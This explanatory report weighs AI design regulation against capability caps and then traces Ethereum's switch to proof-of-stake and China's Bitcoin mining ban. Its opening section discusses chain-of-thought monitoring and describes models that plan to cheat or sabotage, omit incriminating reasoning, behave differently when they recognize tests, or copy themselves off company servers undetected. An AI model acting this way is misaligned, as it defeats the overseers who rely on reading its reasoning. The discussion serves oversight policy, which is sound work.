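# Can regulators steer AI developers toward safer designs instead of capping capabilities?

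## What is the difference between regulating an AI's design and capping its capabilities?

Governments have two broad ways to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A capability cap limits what an AI system may be able to do. Design regulation influences how developers build their systems, so that people can see what a system is about to do and stop it. For cars, a limit on engine power would be a cap, and a rule requiring good brakes would be a design rule.

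The choice between regulating an AI's design and capping its capabilities depends on the fact that today's systems write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. Other designs would remove this readable reasoning.

### How a language model produces text

Most AI systems that concern regulators are built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which combines a token's numbers with information about the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of the likely ones. The software adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 500 tokens takes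 500 passes through the layers.

Nearly all leading models use a network structure called the Transformer, in which information moves only upward through the layers during a pass. The top layers' results can return to the bottom layers only through the token that the model writes. If a network has 100 layers, the model gets about 100 steps in sequence before a token appears, however hard the question. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working and builds on them as it goes, the longest possible chain grows to about 100,000 steps. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this matters for safety because any long enough piece of step-by-step reasoning in a Transformer has to pass through the text at some point.

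This written reasoning is the model's chain of thought. Developers now train models to produce a lot of it, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. Because this training mostly grades the answer rather than the reasoning, it puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Models that were about to cheat or sabotage a task have often written down their intention first, so a person or a second program can read it and step in. Monitorability is researchers' term for how well people or other software can tell, from a model's reasoning and actions, what it is about to do and why.

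Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a model's written reasoning can miss harmful behavior. A model can leave the incriminating part out of the text, and some harmful acts need no long reasoning. Models may also stop reasoning in readable text. Researchers have experimented with latent reasoning, nicknamed "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its internal numbers and may never need to write its reasoning down.

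### What a developer chooses

Engineers often use "architecture" to mean only the network. A regulator needs a broader definition that covers how the whole AI system is built: the network's structure, the training method, and the tools, memory and permissions around the model.

The network's structure limits how much computation can happen between one written token and the next. If a developer runs the same layers several times per token, a structure called recurrent depth, more of the thinking happens unseen. The training method includes the data and the rewards. A developer might penalize long reasoning to save money, but this can lead the model to skip steps that a monitor needs to read.

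The system around a model determines whether it can run code, remember last week's work or spend money. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that capabilities and risks increasingly come from this "scaffolding" and from the computing power that runs the system, as well as from the model itself. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous if it has an administrator's password. So a government could regulate design by setting rules for a model's permissions, without setting any for its neural network.

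### Five levers and one worry

One worry is that a company could give a model access to its servers, the model could plan how to copy itself to a machine outside the company's control, and nobody would notice until it had done so. Governments have five kinds of policy tools that apply to this risk.

A design standard is a rule about how developers must or must not build a product. For AI, it might forbid latent reasoning in any model that can access its own parameters (the trained numbers that make up the model), or require a separate program to approve every large outgoing transfer. Inspectors can check compliance from plans and code before anything goes wrong. But a developer can follow the rule and still release a model whose written reasoning leaves out what it plans to do.

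A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. The regulator might stage 100 escape attempts and require the developer's monitoring to catch 95 of them. A developer of a latent-reasoning model could pass if it had found some other way to read the model's internals. The standard depends entirely on the test, which is a weakness because models sometimes recognize tests and may behave differently when they do.

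A disclosure duty would require the developer to report what it has built and what its own tests found. This would not by itself stop the escape, but the company, its insurer or a regulator might learn beforehand that nobody can read this model's reasoning, and keep the model off the servers. Korbak and colleagues recommend a voluntary version in which developers would publish monitorability results alongside each model and document any decision to release a model with a new architecture and no readable reasoning.

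An incentive makes one design more profitable without requiring it. A government could buy only AI services whose reasoning auditors can read, subsidize computing time for the developers who build them, tax opaque models, or shield the makers of readable ones from some lawsuits. The company in the example could still choose the opaque model if it was good enough to outweigh the financial disadvantage. The European Union's AI Act already contains a small incentive like this, though it rewards openness rather than monitorability. Its *Article 53* exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a model under an open-source license and publish its parameters and information on its architecture, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

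A capability cap forbids the ability itself. It might ban training any model that can break out of a well-defended network. Since that ability is hard to know in advance, the cap might instead limit the computing power used in training. A cap protects people even when every monitor fails, because a model too weak to carry out a harmful plan can't do damage with it. But it treats readable and unreadable models of equal strength the same, so it gives developers no reason to prefer readable ones. It also gives up whatever good the stronger models would have done.

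Actual rules mix these approaches. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and promise to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This works as a performance standard for developers with convincing safeguards and as a cap for those without them.

### Why the rules count computing power, and why that works less well than it did

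A regulator cannot observe a model's abilities before the model exists, but it can observe how much computation goes into training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces the use of computation as a stand-in for ability to the "scaling laws", the finding that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as developers add computing power and data. The size of a training run therefore gave a rough forecast of the result. Computing power is also practical to regulate because officials can measure, detect and withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025).

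The EU's AI Act sets a training threshold of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26, as does California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Developers who cross either of the two thresholds now in force take on extra duties but may continue. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a true cap, under which governments would prohibit training above a threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that made the threshold easier to get around.

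Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years and one month. At the fast end, it would take less than seven months to fall that far. A legislature that revised its threshold every few years could roughly keep up with the slow rate, but not with the fast one.

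Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run by using more computing power when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before replying, and other companies soon copied the approach. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, many people had expected the next leap to come from a much larger training run. Instead, o1 improved when it had more time to think, and a far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the 10^26 threshold. Developers can also stay below the threshold by building on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the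 original run.

Even measuring training computation has become harder. Under older methods, about 99% of it went into one initial run. By mid-2025, outside observers estimated that training after that run made up 10 to 20% of the total, and they expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a regulator should count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a run that crashed and had to start again. Different jurisdictions can answer these questions differently, and a developer near a regulatory threshold has reason to favor the answer that keeps it below.

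Lawmakers foresaw some of this. California counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its total, and a state department must review the definition every year from January 2027. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Developers may contest it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission may designate other models. Neither total includes the computing power a model uses to answer. Adding it would help only for a while, because better algorithms reduce it too, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes. However, Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of thinking require a lot of hardware, only large clusters could supply it, and a strict regime would already be monitoring those.

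Training compute is still a fair way to decide which developers a regulator should pay attention to, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, and a cap would need an accurate measure of that. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather choose which companies to cover by their total spending on research or computing, but they concede that nobody has found a property of models that works better as a trigger than training compute.

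### What binding law requires at the end of 2026

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models above its threshold to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on advanced models, and its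 binding federal measures are mainly export controls on AI chips. A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but it is not law. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, by Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), still described a patchwork of rules.

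Neither the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor SB 53 prescribes or forbids a model architecture. The EU does require developers to document the architecture, the number of parameters, and their key design choices with the reasons for them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also promise, with an exception for some safer models, to let independent evaluators read a model's chains of thought where these are available, but they do not have to build a model that reasons readably. The Code lists chain-of-thought transparency as one example of a safeguard that a company might adopt. The nine practices that the AI Act bans outright, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, are uses such as social scoring, not ways of building a model. SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that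 deceives it to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but does not specify how to build a model that people can monitor.

The closest thing to a design rule now in force is a labeling requirement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that since August 2026, companies in the EU market have had to build chatbots that tell users they are talking to a machine, and to embed machine-readable marks in generated content. The AI Act also requires developers to design systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, so that people can oversee them, but that part will not apply before December 2027. Both rules govern the product around the model, not how the model reasons. European officials can already obtain much of the information they would need to apply a rule on architecture, but they have no such rule.

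Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because two designs did much the same job of protecting a shared ledger from fraud. In proof-of-work, computers compete by using electricity to perform calculations. In proof-of-stake, participants put up a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Some regulators wanted to get rid of proof-of-work, and Ethereum, the largest network to abandon it, switched to proof-of-stake in 2022.

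## Why did Ethereum give up mining, and did regulators have any part in it?

Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers that each keep a copy of the same ledger. The ledger records who owns the network's coin, ether, and the computers also run small programs that people use to trade and lend. No company or official has the final say over the ledger, so the computers need a consensus mechanism, a method for agreeing on which transactions are valid and in what order they happened. Ethereum used proof-of-work from its launch in 2015 until September 15, 2022, when an upgrade called the Merge switched it to proof-of-stake. Its developers had intended to switch since before the launch, and regulators had very little to do with it.

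### How the two mechanisms stop cheating

The main fraud both mechanisms must prevent is spending the same coin twice. A thief could pay for a laptop, wait until it arrives, and then publish a rival version of the ledger in which the payment never happened.

Proof-of-work makes a rival version of the transaction history take a lot of computing power to produce. A miner gathers recent transactions into a batch called a block, adds an arbitrary number, and feeds the result into a formula whose output looks random. The miner keeps changing the number until the output falls below a target, which makes the block valid. The first miner to succeed publishes the block and collects newly created coins plus fees, and everyone else can quickly check the answer. The other computers accept whichever chain of blocks took the most work. To erase a payment, a thief would have to build blocks faster than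 all the honest miners together, which takes more than half of the network's computing power.

Better machines do not reduce the electricity mining takes. When miners solve blocks too quickly, the software makes the blocks harder to solve, which on Ethereum kept them about 13 seconds apart. Beekhuizen (2021) explains in *Ethereum's energy usage will soon decrease by ~99.95%* that honest miners are safe only while they do more work than an attacker with similar machines could. They therefore have to keep many machines running.

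Miners spend more when the reward is higher. Ethereum's miners earned about $22.2 million in a single day in early September 2022, according to the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute's study *The Merge* (2022). If they had spent that much on electricity every day, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would have used about 81 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as Belgium. Actual use was probably well below that, because miners also had to pay for machines and wanted a profit. But whenever the price of ether rose, so did the reward, and people switched on more machines until the extra profit was gone.

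Proof-of-stake protects the ledger from thieves by requiring deposits. Anyone who wants to become a "validator" and help maintain the ledger must lock up 32 ether, worth about $51,000 just before the Merge. Every 12 seconds the software picks one validator at random to propose a block, and other validators vote on it. Validators who do the job earn a modest return. Those who go offline lose a little, and those who sign two conflicting versions of the ledger can lose their whole deposit. A validator needs only an ordinary computer, and a rise in the price of ether makes the deposits more valuable without increasing electricity use.

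Early versions of proof-of-stake had a serious flaw because they lacked the penalty. A mining machine can work on only one version of the ledger at a time, so a miner has to choose. A coin holder could support both versions without losing anything, and so had little reason to resist a fraud. *Slasher* (2014), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposed taking the reward from anyone who signed both versions and giving a third of it to whoever reported them. Ethereum's final design goes further and takes the deposit itself. In an interview with Future, a magazine published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ethereum Foundation researcher Danny Ryan, who helped coordinate the Merge, compared this to burning down an attacker's mining farm, which a proof-of-work network cannot do.

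### How Ethereum changed over

Ethereum's founding white paper already mentioned an expected move to proof-of-stake. The design wasn't ready in 2015, so the network started with mining, and within days of the launch the developers announced a "difficulty bomb" to make sure that mining would end. Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag describe it as extra mining difficulty that doubles every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days at normal speed. It stays negligible for a long time and then becomes overwhelming. Tual (2015), in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, expected the effect to become noticeable after about a year. Three or four months later, the network would reach an "Ice Age" in which nobody could find a block. The network would therefore have to change its software within 16 months, and it could adopt proof-of-stake then if the design had proved itself.

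The switch took seven years. Developers postponed the bomb six times between 2017 and 2022, because each time it was due to go off before proof-of-stake was ready. In 2018 they had also linked proof-of-stake to a much larger plan to divide the network into parallel pieces so that it could handle more traffic. Beiko (2021), in *AllCoreDevs Update 006*, recounts how they gradually separated the two. By late 2020, services built on top of Ethereum looked like a quicker way to handle the traffic, so the developers could bring proof-of-stake forward and leave the rest for later.

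Ethereum's developers first tried the new design on a parallel network. This network, the Beacon Chain, started on December 1, 2020, after people had deposited more than 524,000 ether, according to the official timeline in *The history of Ethereum*. For 21 months its validators proposed blocks and voted on them with real money at risk. They handled none of Ethereum's ordinary transactions, so a failure would have hurt the depositors but left everyone else's coins safe.

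Developers then rehearsed the changeover. *AllCoreDevs Update 011* (Beiko, 2022) describes "shadow forks", copies of the live network on which a few computers went through the Merge early while processing real transactions. Independent teams had written four programs for handling transactions and five for handling consensus, so there were 20 combinations to test. After the shadow forks, developers moved on to three public test networks.

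The switch began when the total work miners had done since 2015 passed a preset figure. The next block came from a validator instead of a miner, and once the validators had finalized it, the network's computers ignored miners' blocks. Balances and programs carried over unchanged, and users had to do nothing. Ryan had estimated that shutting the network down for the switch would take at least three days and more likely a week, which would have been costly for the businesses that relied on it.

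### How much electricity the switch saved

CCRI estimates that the Merge cut Ethereum's electricity use by 99.988%, from 22.9 million megawatt-hours a year to about 2,600. ConsenSys, an Ethereum software company, commissioned the study. The figure is a forecast based on measurements CCRI took of individual computers shortly before the switch. Nobody metered the whole network before and after.

For mining, CCRI started from the network's total computing rate, worked out which machines could run at a profit, and added up their electricity use. This is hard because miners keep their locations and equipment secret. The researcher Alex de Vries instead started from miners' income and estimated about 78 million megawatt-hours, more than three times CCRI's figure.

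The other half of the comparison was easier, since the Beacon Chain was already running. CCRI ran the software for 48 hours at a time on three computers, ranging from a compact machine with a laptop processor to a powerful workstation, and measured the power each drew at the plug. Nobody knew what hardware validators used, so CCRI assumed that half of the network resembled the middle computer and a quarter resembled each of the others, which gave an average of 62 watts. It multiplied this by the 4,755 computers that a monitoring service had found on the network. The hardware split was a guess, but it hardly affects the result, since the reduction would still have been 99.97% if every computer had been the workstation.

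A later study supports the finding. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) estimates that Ethereum now uses 7,870 megawatt-hours a year, more than 99.9% less than before the Merge. This is three times CCRI's estimate, because the Cambridge researchers counted 8,522 computers and found that they used more power on average.

Some claims at the time overstated the energy savings. Buterin repeated a colleague's estimate that the Merge would reduce the world's electricity use by 0.2%. On CCRI's figures, the reduction was closer to 0.1%, and even that assumes the miners switched their machines off.

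### Why the miners could not stop it

The miners lost millions of dollars a day in income, as they had expected to. Upgrades in 2017 and 2019 had already cut their reward from 5 ether per block to 3 and then to 2. In 2021 they fought a third change, EIP-1559. Until then, users had paid transaction fees to the miners. Under EIP-1559, the network would destroy most of each fee, and miners would keep only a tip.

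Miners had a lot of money at stake. They had earned a record $1.3 billion in February 2021, about half of it from fees, according to *Ethereum's 'EIP 1559' Fee Market Overhaul Greenlit for July*. Mining pools, in which miners combine their machines and share the earnings, campaigned against EIP-1559, and pools with over 60% of the network's computing power came out against it. Some miners planned to gather in a single pool on April 1 as a show of force, but a week later that pool had only about a fifth of the network's computing power. Others had refused to join because they owned ether and did not want to damage its value. EIP-1559 took effect in August 2021 anyway, and Buterin told Leising (2021), in *Ethereum’s inventor claims the network is ready for a major update*, that this showed the network was ready for the Merge.

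Miners lost even though they had a majority of the computing power, because they only choose which valid block comes next, not what makes a block valid. Exchanges, businesses and careful users run software that rejects any block that breaks the rules, however much computing work went into it. Miners who kept to the old rules would have earned coins that the exchanges did not recognize as ether.

Miners had even less leverage over the Merge, because the new design did not need them. In March 2021, during the fee dispute, Buterin published *Quick merge via fork choice change*, which outlined how Ethereum could drop mining at short notice. CoinDesk's *Valid Points* interpreted it as a warning to miners against further agitation. Miners also could not win by refusing to update their software, because the difficulty bomb would eventually slow the old version to a halt.

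Some miners decided to keep mining on ETHPoW, a breakaway network that would copy Ethereum's ledger (Locke, 2022, *Ethereum miners behind proposed fork say they’ve dismantled the ‘difficulty bomb’*). Owners of ether would receive one new coin for each ether they held. Buterin said that most of the plan's supporters wanted "to make a quick buck" (Locke, 2022, *Vitalik Buterin not worried about Ethereum fork*). Much of the lending and trading on Ethereum used digital dollars issued by two companies, Circle and Tether, which promised to redeem them for real dollars. In August 2022 both companies said they would support only the proof-of-stake network, so the copied digital dollars on ETHPoW were worthless. ETHPoW launched, but its coin soon lost most of its value, and few users or developers moved to the network.

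The hardware fared better than the breakaway coin. Most Ethereum miners used graphics cards, which have other uses. Many first switched to mining smaller coins such as Ethereum Classic. So many miners switched that within days, a typical miner paying ordinary electricity prices was losing money. Some then sold their cards to gamers, and a few mining companies began renting out computing power, including for AI. Owners of specialized Ethereum mining machines had fewer options.

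### Did regulation cause the switch?

The timing suggests that regulation did not cause the Merge, because Ethereum's developers committed to abandoning mining before governments acted against it. Buterin argued for proof-of-stake in January 2014, and the difficulty bomb dates from 2015. By the end of 2020, depositors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Beacon Chain. China's nationwide crackdown on mining came in 2021, and the European Parliament voted on phasing out proof-of-work in March 2022. A White House report that raised the possibility of limiting proof-of-work appeared one week before the Merge.

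The developers gave other reasons at the time. One was security, because a network that holds deposits can punish an attacker. A participant in a 2022 debate among Ethereum researchers, *Why I dread the Merge, and why you should too*, called the energy saving "merely a side effect". Another was the concentration of mining. In *On Stake* (2014), Buterin worried that one Bitcoin mining pool had briefly held over half of that network's computing power. A further reason was cost, because validators have no large electricity bill and Ethereum could pay them far less than it had paid miners. It created about 90% fewer new coins after the Merge.

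Saving energy was also a motive from early on, and Buterin lists it first among the advantages of proof-of-stake in *Slasher*. Public pressure later made it more prominent. Ryan told Future that this happened when artists and other newcomers began using Ethereum to sell digital art and objected to its electricity use. Beekhuizen's post about the coming 99.95% energy saving appeared in May 2021, six days after Tesla stopped accepting bitcoin because of the fossil fuels used to mine it.

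Developers had some reason to present the change as their own idea, and some may have worried privately about future rules. But the schedule depended on the state of the software. When they postponed the bomb for the last time in June 2022, the developer Andrew Ashikhmin told Locke (2022) that developers did not want to rush the Merge with unfinished code. The clearest government contribution was indirect. China's crackdown led Sparkpool, one of the largest pools that had opposed EIP-1559, to close in 2021, removing a possible opponent of the Merge.

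The Merge is good evidence that a large system can replace a central part of its design without losing its users. But the people who controlled Ethereum's design already wanted to change it, so the Merge is weak evidence that a government can cause such a change.

### How US securities regulators treated staking

Environmental policy favored proof-of-stake, but US securities regulation soon made it riskier to offer. Under American law, an arrangement can count as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Someone who hands coins to a company for a regular return fits that description better than a miner who buys and runs machines. On the day of the Merge, Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), suggested to reporters that coins that pay holders for staking might be securities.

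In February 2023 the SEC sued Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange that pooled its customers' coins, staked them and advertised returns of up to 21% a year. The SEC alleged that Kraken had not registered this service as a security or given investors the information that registration requires. Kraken paid $30 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and closed the service to American customers. That June the SEC sued Coinbase, a larger exchange, partly over staking. When investment funds that hold ether began trading in the United States in July 2024, they did not stake it, so their investors did not earn staking returns.

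The SEC had a reasonable concern about companies that promise high returns and disclose little, and it was not trying to protect mining. Americans could still stake their own coins if they had 32 ether and some technical skill. The burden fell on people with smaller holdings, who needed a company or a pooled service to stake for them.

Under new leadership, the SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025. In May, its staff said in a nonbinding statement that ordinary staking, including through a company that holds customers' coins, does not involve offering securities. The staff had given a similar assurance two months earlier to miners using proof of work, the more polluting design. A government that wanted AI developers to keep their models' reasoning readable could similarly undermine its own goal if its privacy or copyright rules made it legally risky to store that reasoning or show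 it to auditors.

### Does proof-of-stake concentrate power?

Critics of proof-of-stake say it gives control to the rich, because validators earn in proportion to their deposits and people who bought ether cheaply in the early years can live off the returns. *Why I dread the Merge* also argues that stakers would be easy for a government to pressure. Miners have to own buildings, machines and sources of power, and they plan for threats to them, while stakers rent space in ordinary data centers and have little to defend themselves with.

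Defenders replied in the same debate that these problems are worse in mining. Large mining farms use so much electricity that officials can find them, and one manufacturer, Bitmain, sold more than half of all Bitcoin mining equipment. Mining also favors size more strongly, because big operations get cheaper electricity and machines, whereas a validator with 32 ether earns about the same percentage as one with 32,000. If a group of validators took over, the other users could agree on a new version of the ledger that destroys the attackers' deposits, but miners who attacked would still have their machines.

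The critics' most serious evidence is the growth of staking services. Many people do not have 32 ether or do not want to run a computer all day, so they use a service such as Lido, which gives them a tradable token in return for their coins. Lido handled about 30% of all staked ether in 2022. Anyone who controls a third of the deposits can stop the network from finalizing blocks, and anyone who controls two thirds can finalize whatever they like. Ryan warned that services should stay below these thresholds for their own good, but in June 2022 the holders of Lido's governance token rejected a proposal to explore a limit. The network's computers are also somewhat concentrated. The Cambridge researchers found that 64% are in cloud and corporate data centers and 31% are in the United States.

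No successful attack on Ethereum's consensus has settled the argument since the Merge. Proof-of-stake and mining have different weak points, and proof-of-stake does not clearly concentrate power more than mining did. But the switch did not remove the problem of concentration, though some early supporters of proof-of-stake had hoped it would. In 2014 Buterin called proof-of-stake "essentially a perfect solution" to that problem, provided developers could make it work.

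### Why Bitcoin still uses mining

Bitcoin is the largest cryptocurrency and, as Gizmodo noted after the Merge, by far the largest source of emissions from mining. Giving up mining would save much more electricity for Bitcoin than it did for Ethereum, but there is no serious plan to do so.

Miners are part of the reason Bitcoin has not given up mining. Their chips can do only one kind of calculation, so the miners could not turn to gaming or AI as the owners of graphics cards did, and a switch would make most of their equipment worthless. But they probably could not prevent a switch by themselves. In 2017, companies and miners with more than 80% of Bitcoin's computing power agreed to double the size of its blocks, but they had to give up because too many users objected.

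The larger obstacle is that most Bitcoin users don't want to switch. Many of them value the coin because its rules hardly ever change, and they consider the electricity use worthwhile because it ties the ledger's security to a physical resource that nobody can fake. Ether buyers knew from the start that mining was supposed to be temporary, but nobody promised bitcoin buyers the same. Bitcoin also has no difficulty bomb, and no organization with the influence that the Ethereum Foundation had over its network's plans.

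In March 2022 Greenpeace and other environmental groups launched a campaign, with $5 million from a cryptocurrency billionaire, to persuade Bitcoin's developers and backers to abandon proof-of-work. The campaign won little support from them, and Bitcoin still uses proof-of-work. Governments that wanted to reduce Bitcoin's electricity use could not count on its users to change the design, so several targeted miners instead.

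## What happened when governments tried to ban or phase out mining?

Governments that objected to Bitcoin's electricity use could restrict where people mined, what fuel powered the machines, or which consensus mechanism a coin used. China banned mining in 2021. In 2022 New York State stopped issuing certain permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supply miners directly. That same year, members of the European Parliament tried to keep coins off the EU market unless they met environmental standards that proof-of-work was unlikely to meet. The European proposal was the only one of the three aimed at a coin's design, and it never became law.

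### How China closed its mines

For years China was the center of Bitcoin mining. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put its share of the network's computing power at 75.5% in September 2019. Chinese miners moved their machines with the seasons, spending the rainy months in Sichuan, which had surplus hydropower, and the dry months in regions such as Xinjiang that burn a lot of coal.

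Some local governments in China encouraged Bitcoin mining. In 2020 Sichuan published a list of "model" companies that used surplus hydropower, and several were mining companies, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's Latest Crackdown on Cryptocurrencies* (2021). The central government was more restrictive. It barred banks from Bitcoin business in 2013 and shut domestic cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017. In 2019 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, proposed listing mining as an industry to eliminate, but left it off the final list.

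The closures began in Inner Mongolia, which had about 8% of the world's Bitcoin mining. In February 2021 the region proposed to shut every mine by the end of April to meet its energy targets, and a formal notice followed on March 9, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). Local officials also set up a platform for the public to report miners.

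On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet, chaired by Vice Premier Liu He, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The call was one line in the summary of a meeting on several subjects, but no Chinese body so senior had made one before. Over the following weeks Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan ordered mines to close and told power plants to stop supplying them. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that Sichuan's notice covered 26 suspected mining projects. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) noted that Liu's order was meant to protect economic stability rather than reduce emissions. This may explain why officials closed mines that ran on surplus hydropower as well as coal.

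In September the planning agency and ten other national bodies issued a nationwide notice prohibiting new mining projects, telling existing ones to wind down, and forbidding power companies to supply them. Beijing would also consider whether local officials had kept new mines out when it assessed their record on saving energy (Xinhua, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021). In a companion notice, the People's Bank of China declared business activities related to cryptocurrency illegal. Chinese courts then refused to enforce mining contracts, so anyone who paid in advance for machines or a share in a mine could lose the money.

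### Where the miners went

Researchers estimate the combined computing power of the world's mining machines, called the hash rate, from how fast new blocks appear and how hard they are to find. In May 2021 Bitcoin miners were making about 160 quintillion guesses per second. The estimate fell to a low of 57 quintillion on June 27, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Luck affects how many blocks miners find on any one day, so the low point probably exaggerates the fall. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) found that the hash rate in early July was 45% below its level in May.

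By December 21 the hash rate was back to 194 quintillion, close to its peak before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248 quintillion.

Mining recovered so fast partly because Bitcoin pays a fixed number of new coins per block, however many machines are competing. After the network lost 45% of its computing power, the software made blocks easier to find, and the remaining 55% of the machines shared the whole reward. Each earned about 1.8 times (1 ÷ 0.55) as many coins as before. The ban therefore made mining more profitable everywhere else, which gave foreign miners a reason to expand and Chinese miners a reason to ship their machines abroad. Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity moves to places where the restriction does not apply.

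Some companies began moving within days. On May 24, BIT Mining, based in Shenzhen, announced an investment in a Kazakh data center. By June 21 it had delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan and expected to deliver 2,600 more by the end of the month. Ebang, a manufacturer that made over 90% of its revenue in China, told investors it expected no direct or immediate impact because its customers would take their machines overseas.

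The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks the location of mining through mining pools, whose members reveal their internet addresses when they connect. Its map shows these shares of the global hash rate:

| | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

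China's share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the May order, so the ban did not cause all of this movement. Kazakhstan also proved a poor refuge. It had repeated power cuts in late 2021, and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 took many miners offline. The government then raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners.

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining rose from zero in August 2021 to 22.3% in September, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners had kept running and had used virtual private networks, which disguise a computer's location, to appear to be abroad. As the miners grew more confident, they switched to faster services inside China and reappeared there on the researchers' map. Germany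 and Ireland had persistently high shares on the map for a similar reason, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

But China's large share of mining before the ban was real, and most of its machines probably did stop for a while. De Vries and colleagues compared the map, which used mining pools' data, with the hash rate, the network's total computing power. The map put 44% of mining in China before the crackdown, and the hash rate then fell by 45%. Kazakhstan had 18% of mining on the map, and the hash rate fell by 15% when the country's internet went down. The most likely explanation is that most Chinese miners switched off in June and some of them restarted over the summer with their locations hidden.

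Miners had several ways to avoid detection. A person who had surveyed mining sites told Caixin that some operators had bought their own hydropower equipment, and had mounted machines on trucks so they could leave before an inspection. An industry insider said others bribed local officials. The head of a large mining pool thought inspectors would find big mines but would probably miss a few dozen machines in a warehouse or beside a small dam.

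Mining in China has continued despite the ban. According to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025), China had 14% of the global hash rate in October 2025, the third-largest share, as miners took advantage of cheap electricity and a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces. The global hash rate was then more than six times its May 2021 level, so China's share represented about twice the computing power it had before the ban. But new machines need much less electricity per guess. If Chinese miners' machines are about as efficient as everyone else's, the miners probably use a third to a half less electricity in total than before the ban.

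The ban considerably reduced mining in China, which may count as a success for a government worried about its own power supply and financial system. But it reduced mining worldwide for at most about half a year.

### What the move did to emissions

Bitcoin mining appears to have relied on dirtier electricity after the machines moved. De Vries and colleagues matched the Cambridge map to each country's fuel mix and estimated that the share of renewable energy in Bitcoin mining fell from an average of 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021. The share of natural gas roughly doubled to 30.8%. Miners had lost access to Sichuan's hydropower, and many had gone to Kazakhstan, where old and inefficient power stations burn hard coal.

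The study estimated mining's power demand in August 2021 at 13.39 gigawatts, or about 117 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Each kilowatt-hour released an average of 558 grams of carbon dioxide, for a total of 65.4 million metric tons a year, more than Greece emits. At the 2020 average of 478 grams, the same electricity would have produced about 56 million tons, so the dirtier mix of power sources added about 9 million.

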